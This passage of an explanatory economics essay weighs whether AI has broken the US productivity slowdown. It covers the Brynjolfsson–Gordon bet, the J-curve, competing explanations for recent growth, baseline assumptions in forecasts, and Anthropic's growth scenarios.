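Counting from the end of 2019, and ignoring compounding, Brynjolfsson needs 18 points of growth over ten years. The first six and three-quarter years have supplied most of it:

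growth so far = 6.75 × 2.2 ≈ 14.9 points

growth still needed = (18 − 14.9) ÷ 3.25 ≈ 1 percent a year

Gordon's long-run forecast for productivity growth was slightly above 1 percent. Brynjolfsson could therefore narrowly win the bet even if growth fell immediately to about that rate. This comparison is rough because Gordon's forecast covers the whole economy and the bet covers only nonfarm businesses. On the forecasting site Metaculus, 14 forecasters answering *Will Private Nonfarm business productivity growth average over 1.8 percent per year* gave Brynjolfsson a 66 percent chance of winning, which looks low given this arithmetic.

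Revisions could still change the odds. The bureau plans to publish a revised third-quarter figure on 8 December 2026, but cutting that quarter's annual rate of 3.6 percent by a full percentage point would lower the average since 2019 by only about 0.04 points. The bureau's annual revisions matter more, and the latest one raised growth in both 2024 and 2025 by 0.2 points.

The release also shows that hours worked in nonfarm business have grown 0.4 percent a year since 2019, the rate Gordon forecast for the whole economy. His productivity forecast, however, has been too low. Brynjolfsson can win the bet without being right about AI, because the bet depends only on how much productivity grows, whatever the cause.

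### The J-curve

Brynjolfsson warned that AI might lower measured productivity before raising it, a pattern that he, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson call the productivity J-curve. In *Understanding AI and Productivity*, a paper for the Economic Innovation Group, Syverson (2026) explains the pattern using the example of a company that pays employees to redesign the organization around AI.

Suppose a firm's 100 employees produce 100 units a year. If the firm moves ten of them to the redesign, the other 90 produce 90 units, and measured output per worker falls by 10 percent. If the ten had built an office building instead, statisticians would have counted it as output. They do not count a better-organized firm, although it is also an investment in future production.

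The next year the ten workers return to their old jobs, and the redesigned firm produces 115 units. Measured output per worker rises by 28 percent, from 0.90 to 1.15. If statisticians had valued the redesign at ten units, they would have recorded no fall in the first year and a rise of 15 percent in the second. Measured TFP growth is also too high in the later period, because statisticians don't subtract the contribution of the improved organization, which is a form of capital.

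Syverson and his coauthors found that the period of understatement could last well over a decade for earlier technologies. This makes the theory hard to test, because someone who expects AI to raise productivity can attribute weak productivity growth to the early part of the curve and strong growth to the later part.

It also makes the growth since 2019 harder to credit to AI. If firms are still reorganizing, AI should be holding measured productivity down. Brynjolfsson, whom McAfee quotes, answers that the 2025 data suggest the economy is moving into a "harvest phase". He told Fortune (2026) about "a small cohort of power users" who now finish weeks of work in hours.

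Jason Furman, who chaired the White House Council of Economic Advisers under President Obama, sees smaller gains so far. Interviewed by Feng (2026) for *Has AI Really Raised Productivity?*, an article in the Chinese business outlet Yicai, he guessed that about 10 percent of firms have worked out how to use AI and gained a lot from it. Some others have hired people to explore AI but have produced little from it yet. Most have not adopted it on any scale.

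### Did AI cause the rise?

The timing suggests that something other than AI started the faster productivity growth. Syverson dates its start to mid-2022, after the distortions of the pandemic had worn off, when investment in AI was still small and ChatGPT had not been released. He notes that Americans had begun changing jobs and starting businesses more often during the pandemic, which fits the timing better and reverses one of the trends that had made Gordon pessimistic.

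Productivity growth has not sped up as AI has spread. The Bureau of Labor Statistics puts it at 2.0 percent in 2023, 3.2 percent in 2024, 2.3 percent in 2025 and 2.1 percent over the year to the third quarter of 2026. These figures are too noisy to rule out a contribution from AI, and Syverson thinks AI becomes a more plausible cause of the faster growth the longer it lasts.

Syverson also compared the change in each industry's contribution to national productivity growth between 2007–2019 and 2019–2025 with the share of its firms that used AI, weighted by employment. Industries that used more AI improved more, but the relationship was weak enough to be chance. This is largely because of retail, where productivity accelerated sharply although few firms use AI. The correlation more than doubles without retail, but Syverson admits that dropping an inconvenient industry puts him on "thin statistical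 ice".

Even a strong correlation would be hard to interpret, because the industries that use AI most are information, finance and professional services, where many people can also work from home. A study by Gordon and Hassan Sayed, as summarized by the think tank AEI, attributed the productivity surge of 2020 and early 2021 entirely to businesses whose employees could work remotely. Syverson's comparison includes those years, so it could reflect remote work as well as AI.

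CSIS's *America's Unproven Productivity Boom, and the Cost of Misreading the Data* offers another explanation, which is that firms kept more workers than they needed in 2020 and 2021 because they expected demand to rebound. They could later raise output without hiring, which raises output per hour. The figures for 2024 fit this well, since output grew by 3.2 percent and hours did not grow. But a firm can use up its spare workers only once, so this explanation becomes less likely with every year that productivity keeps growing at more than 2 percent.

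Some economists doubt that technology has improved much. Frey (2026), in *AI Productivity Growth Won't Match the Computer Revolution*, prefers a San Francisco Fed series that adjusts for how intensively firms use their workers and machines. He reports that it grew by 0.2 percent year on year, while the headline measure grew at a 1.8 percent annual rate in the last quarter of 2025. The two figures are hard to compare because one covers a year and the other a single quarter. Frey also calls both measures labor productivity, but the San Francisco Fed's series is best known as a measure of TFP. One year of either measure is also weak evidence of a trend.

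Ilian Mihov, an economist at the business school INSEAD, similarly told Feng that growth in output per hour in 2024 and 2025 did not come from TFP, and that TFP had fallen in 2026. Syverson, by contrast, finds the same pickup since 2022 in both TFP and labor productivity. If Mihov is right, workers are producing more mainly because they have more equipment. AI could still be partly responsible, since data centers are equipment too, but growth from added equipment would not be the technical progress Brynjolfsson predicted.

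Furman, one of the few to put a number on AI's share, told Feng that AI may have added about half a percentage point in total to productivity since 2019. Productivity has grown 0.7 points a year faster over that period than it did in 2007–2019, which adds up to almost 5 points, so on his guess AI accounts for about a tenth of the pickup. Carollo and colleagues also think that AI has had little effect on productivity so far and that the causes of the pickup came before generative AI spread. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Goldman finds 'no meaningful relationship between AI and productivity'*, reports that the bank's analysts found gains of about 30 percent in two specific uses but none they could detect across the economy.

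These findings are mostly about generative AI. Rock told McAfee that the current figures probably reflect the machine learning systems of the 2010s, and that generative AI is too new to affect them. That would explain the timing, but McAfee gives no data to support it. McAfee, Rock and Brynjolfsson cofounded a company that helps businesses adopt AI.

Gordon was still skeptical when Marketplace interviewed him in March 2025. He expected AI to raise productivity but said "it's not going to be a revolution". He said smartphones and apps had been minor compared with replacing horses with trucks and trains with airplanes. He doubted that AI could automate enough work to make much difference to the whole economy, though he said he would be happy to be wrong.

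## How AI forecasts use the slow-growth baseline

Most economists who study AI and growth estimate how much AI will add to a baseline, the growth rate they expect without it. *Forecasts of AI & Economic Growth* (Cunningham 2025) lists 14 such estimates, ranging from 0.07 to 30 percentage points a year. The baseline gets less attention than AI's contribution, though it can matter more.

The baseline also determines what it would mean for AI to "break" slow growth. It could mean that growth in output per hour returns to its long-run average of about 2.2 percent a year, or that it reaches roughly 3 percent, as in the 1995–2004 boom. (Gordon puts growth in that boom at 2.5 percent, partly because he includes government.) It could also mean explosive growth, with GDP rising by 10 to 30 percent a year or more.

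| Annual growth in output per hour | What it would resemble | Total rise after ten years |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 percent | 2007–2019 | 16 percent |
| 2.2 percent | The average since 1947 | 24 percent |
| 3 percent | The boom of 1995–2004 | 34 percent |
| 10 percent | The low end of explosive growth | 159 percent |

Productivity growth has already been back at its long-run average since 2019, mostly for reasons other than AI.

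### Is AI already in the baseline?

Many forecasters start from the projections of the Congressional Budget Office (CBO), which already include some effect from AI. In *The Economic Outlook for 2026 to 2036 in 17 Slides* (2026), CBO projects that real GDP will grow by an average of 1.8 percent a year from 2027 to 2036. Its summary of the same outlook says it expects productivity to grow faster as generative AI spreads, while an aging population holds back the labor supply. Dynan, Elmendorf and Sheiner (2026), in *How Might Fiscal Policy Respond to the Rise of Artificial Intelligence?*, say that CBO's projections have AI adding 0.1 percentage points a year to total factor productivity growth in nonfarm business. According to Fortune (2026), this AI effect raises output by about 1 percent by 2036.

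Someone who expects AI to add half a point a year to growth should add only about 0.4 points to CBO's growth projection, because it already includes about 0.1 points from AI. Dynan and colleagues avoid this double counting by defining their scenarios as effects beyond those CBO has assumed.

Economists at Anthropic, the company that makes the AI model Claude, assume in *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026) that GDP would grow by 2 percent a year without AI. CBO's equivalent is about 1.7 percent. The difference of 0.3 percentage points is nearly as large as the 0.4 points that AI adds to growth in 2030 in the paper's most cautious scenario.

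Forecasters who add AI's effect to a baseline also assume that every other source of growth will continue as before. Dynan and colleagues point to research showing that output per person has grown at a fairly stable rate for 150 years, even though major technologies arrived only occasionally. Electricity and computers helped sustain that rate. AI may take their place as a source of growth as their effects fade, in which case growth would stay near 2 percent even though AI was important.

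### One formula, two answers

Two papers from 2024 show how far apart careful estimates can be. Daron Acemoglu, an economist at MIT, and the economists Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel used the same formula:

TFP gain = share of the economy's tasks affected × average cost saving

If tasks that make up 10 percent of the economy become 20 percent cheaper, the economy can produce the same output with 2 percent fewer resources. MIT Stone Center's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI on Productivity* breaks down each side's answer. The labor share is included because AI is assumed to reduce labor costs, which are only part of total costs.

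| | Acemoglu | Aghion and Bunel |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks exposed to AI, as a share of GDP | 20% | 60% |
| Share of those that firms can profitably automate | 23% | 50% |
| **Share of tasks affected** | **4.6%** | **30%** |
| Saving in labor costs | 27% | 40% |
| Labor share | 53.5% | 57% |
| **Average cost saving** | **14.4%** | **22.8%** |
| **TFP gain over ten years** | **0.66%** | **6.8%** |

Aghion and Bunel's estimate is ten times the first, mostly because they expect AI to affect 6.5 times as many tasks. The cost saving they expect is only 1.6 times as large. So the dispute is much more about how widely firms will use AI than about how well it works when they do.

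Acemoglu took the 23 percent from a study of computer vision, which is a doubtful guide to what language models can do profitably. But he thought his result might be too high. The early evidence came from tasks that are easy to learn, and Cunningham reports that allowing for harder ones brought the gain below 0.53 percent. Aghion and Bunel checked their figures against history. AI would add about 0.8 percentage points to annual productivity growth if it matches the digital boom in the United States, and 1.3 points if it matches electricity in 1920s Europe.

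The MIT Stone Center comparison, updated in November 2026, still lists the 2024 inputs for both papers. There is now some data to hold them against. Korinek and colleagues estimate that in mid-2026 AI could affect 14 percent of tasks and that people used it for about 10 percent of the work within those tasks. In their middle scenario, the gain is about 0.35 (in logs) wherever people use AI, and labor earns 60 percent of income. Multiplying these together gives a rough estimate of AI's effect so far:

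0.14 × 0.10 × 0.35 × 0.60 ≈ 0.3 percent

That is more than two-fifths of Acemoglu's ten-year total and roughly in line with Furman's guess that AI has added half a point to productivity since 2019. The gain per task is an assumption drawn from trials, so the true figure could be lower. Still, Acemoglu's estimate looks too low unless adoption stalls. Aghion and Bunel's estimate requires much wider adoption, since it assumes people use AI for 30 percent of all work and they now use it for only 1.4 percent.

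After ten years, output per hour is 8 points higher with a baseline of 2.2 percent annual growth than with one of 1.5 percent. Acemoglu estimates that AI adds 0.66 percent to TFP, or about 1 percent to output per hour using the conversion that Aghion and Bunel apply. If he is right, whether the faster growth since 2019 lasts matters far more than AI does. Aghion and Bunel estimate an AI effect of about 10 percent of output per hour, which is somewhat larger than the gap between the baselines.

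However, the formula gives a one-time gain, so growth returns to the baseline once firms have automated the tasks worth automating. Fortune (2025) reports that Federal Reserve economists compared inventions that give a one-time gain to the light bulb, which permanently raised output per hour but sped up growth only while people were still installing bulbs. They thought generative AI might do more because it also makes research more efficient.

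In 2023, Baily, Brynjolfsson and Korinek modeled AI's effects on both the level of productivity and its growth rate, according to Cunningham's summary. They assumed that AI would make cognitive workers 30 percent more productive and that cognitive work was 60 percent of the economy, which gives a one-time gain of 18 percent. They then added one percentage point to annual growth for faster innovation. With both effects, output nearly doubles in 20 years, compared with a rise of about a third in their baseline.

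### The case for explosive growth

Some people in the AI industry expect much faster growth, and *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?* (Moll and Imas, 2026) collects several of their predictions. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has said AI could push growth to 10 or 15 percent a year. The essayist Leopold Aschenbrenner wrote of 30 percent or more, and the Anthropic researcher Sholto Douglas advised people to plan for "economic doublings" in the 2030s.

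These numbers rest on the argument that growth is slow because the workforce is growing slowly and new ideas take more and more research to find. Both problems are shortages of people, which AI might relieve.

In standard growth theory, adding machines to a fixed workforce brings smaller and smaller gains because each machine has fewer people to run it. That limit disappears if machines can do all the work themselves. Suppose they can, and a dollar's worth of machines produces a dollar of output a year. If the economy invests 20 percent of its output and 5 percent of the machines wear out each year, the stock of machines and output both grow by 15 percent a year.

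Full automation produces explosive growth only if the machines are cheap relative to what they produce. In today's economy the capital stock is about 3.5 times annual output. If AI machinery also cost 3.5 times its annual output, investing 20 percent of output would add only 5.7 percent to the stock each year, and growth after wear and tear would be 0.7 percent.

Research works similarly. Korinek and colleagues use an estimate that research effort must grow by 3.1 percent a year to keep TFP growing by 1 percent:

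long-run TFP growth = growth of research effort ÷ 3.1

If research effort grew 31 percent a year, total factor productivity (TFP) growth would eventually approach 10 percent. No country can increase its number of scientists that fast forever, but if AI could do the research, effort could grow as fast as the supply of computing power and better software allowed. The extra output would also pay for more computers, which could do more research.

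In a model by the research group Epoch AI, growth can exceed 20 percent once AI has automated 30 percent of tasks, but exceeding 30 percent requires automating 50 to 70 percent of them. Cunningham quotes Ege Erdil, the model's lead author, as saying that he does not personally predict average US growth of 30 percent over the next ten years.

### Anthropic's three scenarios

Korinek and colleagues work out what different assumptions about AI would mean for the US economy by 2030. They attach no probabilities to their scenarios.

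| In 2030 | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks AI can affect | 20% | 30% | 50% |
| Share of that work done with AI | 20% | 40% | 60% |
| Productivity gain where people use AI | 35% | 57% | 123% |
| GDP compared with no AI | +1.6% | +8.3% | +32.4% |
| GDP growth over the year | 2.4% | 5.4% | 15.4% |
| Labor share of income | 59.4% | 56.1% | 45.2% |
| Unemployment | 3.9% | 4.6% | 11.9% |

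The modest scenario reaches roughly Acemoglu's estimate a few years sooner. In the substantial scenario, growth exceeds the 4.7 percent of 1999, the best year of the dot-com boom. In the extreme scenario, GDP ends 40 percent above its mid-2026 level, so growth averages about 10 percent a year and reaches 15.4 percent only at the end.

Faster research contributes almost nothing to the growth. Even in the extreme scenario, AI raises the stock of ideas by only 0.6 percent by 2030, because physical tasks still slow research down and new ideas take time to build up. The growth comes from automating office work and buying the equipment to do it, which leaves the capital stock 56 percent larger than it would be without AI. The GDP gain therefore depends heavily on how easily the economy can supply that capital. In the extreme scenario, the gain is 21 percent if capital is scarce and 43 percent if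 it is unlimited at today's return.

Economists who reviewed the model disagreed about which way it errs. Anthropic's *What will our economic future look like?* reports that some considered the extreme scenario a thought experiment, while more than one thought the model underestimates how much AI could speed up technology. The second objection has some merit, because the model leaves out robots and the feedback between research and automation. But the extreme scenario already assumes a great deal, since Anthropic thinks it would probably require AI that improves itself and rapid adoption.

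### Slow growth as a reason to want AI

Others see stagnation as a reason society needs AI. The investor Peter Thiel, who has complained about slow technological progress for more than a decade, argued in a 2025 New York Times interview that people should try AI because the alternative is stagnation.

CBO expects the US population to grow by 0.3 percent a year over the next decade, half the rate it projected a year earlier, and Fortune reports that the Trump administration hopes new technology will make up for the smaller workforce. Federal debt is also rising faster than the economy. Ma (2026) reports in *CBO chief warns it's 'probably not plausible' that a strong economy alone* that steadying the debt through growth alone would take a rate of 5 to 6 percent, well above the 3 percent Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent has in mind.

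Anthropic's substantial scenario reaches that range in 2030. A smaller boost would help but would not be enough. The debt is now 101 percent of GDP. Dynan and colleagues calculate that in three decades it would reach about 136 percent with an extra half point of TFP growth each year, and 175 percent without it. Most of that improvement comes from letting federal spending grow more slowly than GDP, which Congress may not do. The need for growth is a reason to try AI, but it does not make fast growth more likely.

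### What double-digit growth would require

Moll and Imas are "extremely bullish" about AI and think an explosion in its capabilities is already under way. They also accept that a textbook model can produce explosive growth. Their objection is that such models rest on five assumptions, all of which would have to hold:

1. Automation is fast and reaches the whole economy.
2. People keep spending heavily on the things that AI automates.
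3. Someone buys the extra output, and firms invest to produce it.
4. AI-driven cyber incidents do not destroy economic value.
5. Technology advances explosively because AI automates research.

A short burst of growth does not require every assumption on the list. Growth in Anthropic's extreme scenario passes 15 percent without the fifth assumption and without automating any physical work. The scenario does rely on the third, since it leaves out the shortages of demand that other economists have modeled. Automating office work alone could not keep growth that high for long, because the tasks left to automate would run out.

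Of the five, the first two seem the most likely to fail. Tyler Cowen argued on Marginal Revolution in 2025 that much of the US economy, including health care, education and government, will be slow to use AI well. He guessed that AI would add about half a percentage point to annual growth. As other things become cheaper, these sectors make up a larger share of the economy, so they hold back overall growth more.

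In *Why we won't live in an 'AI economy'* (2026), the Cambridge economist Diane Coyle points out that few studies examine what the extra productivity from AI will be used for. Growth comes from solving problems that people care about, and once a technology has solved one cheaply, spending moves elsewhere. Between the mid-nineteenth and late twentieth centuries, the labor needed to pay for an hour of good reading light fell from three hours to under half a second. Electricity is now indispensable, but generating it makes up only about 2 percent of British GDP. An industry of that size whose productivity grew by 20 percent a year would add only 0.4 percentage points to national growth. Coyle expects value to shift toward human relationships and perhaps handmade goods.

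Optimists can reply that Korinek and colleagues already allow for this shift in spending. In their model, if a task's cost halves relative to everything else, its share of spending falls by about 30 percent, and growth can still exceed 15 percent. Coyle's examples also concern technologies that have finished spreading. Electricity contributed a lot to growth before its share of the economy became small, so her argument better explains why an AI boom would end than why it would never start. She also calls AI's potential for discovery immense.

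That reply is a weaker answer to Cowen. The Anthropic model includes teachers, doctors and nurses among its cognitive workers, and in the extreme scenario, AI does 60 percent of the work it can affect by 2030. If hospitals and schools change as slowly as Cowen expects, adoption elsewhere would have to be even faster to reach that figure. Regulation and public funding protect many of the incumbents in these sectors, which weakens the argument optimists could make that new AI-based firms will replace the slow ones.

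Moll and Imas also suggest asking how much richer people will be in 15 years before naming a growth rate. Becoming twice as rich requires growth of 4.7 percent a year. Becoming ten times as rich requires 16.6 percent, and another 15 years at that rate would make people a hundred times as rich as today. The economist Matt Clancy, quoted by AEI, similarly equates ten years of 20 percent growth with about 90 years of progress at the twentieth-century pace. These comparisons show how much would have to change, though they don't prove that such growth is impossible.

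Moll and Imas consider annual growth of 4 to 5 percent over the next 10 to 15 years much more reasonable than 10 percent or more, though they decline to call it a forecast. Such growth would still be more than double the current baseline and a historic boom. They have also bet that US GDP per person will grow by less than 15 percent in every year through 2033. The bet is a much safer claim than the one in their essay, because they would still win it if growth were 12 percent a year until then, which would prove the essay wrong.
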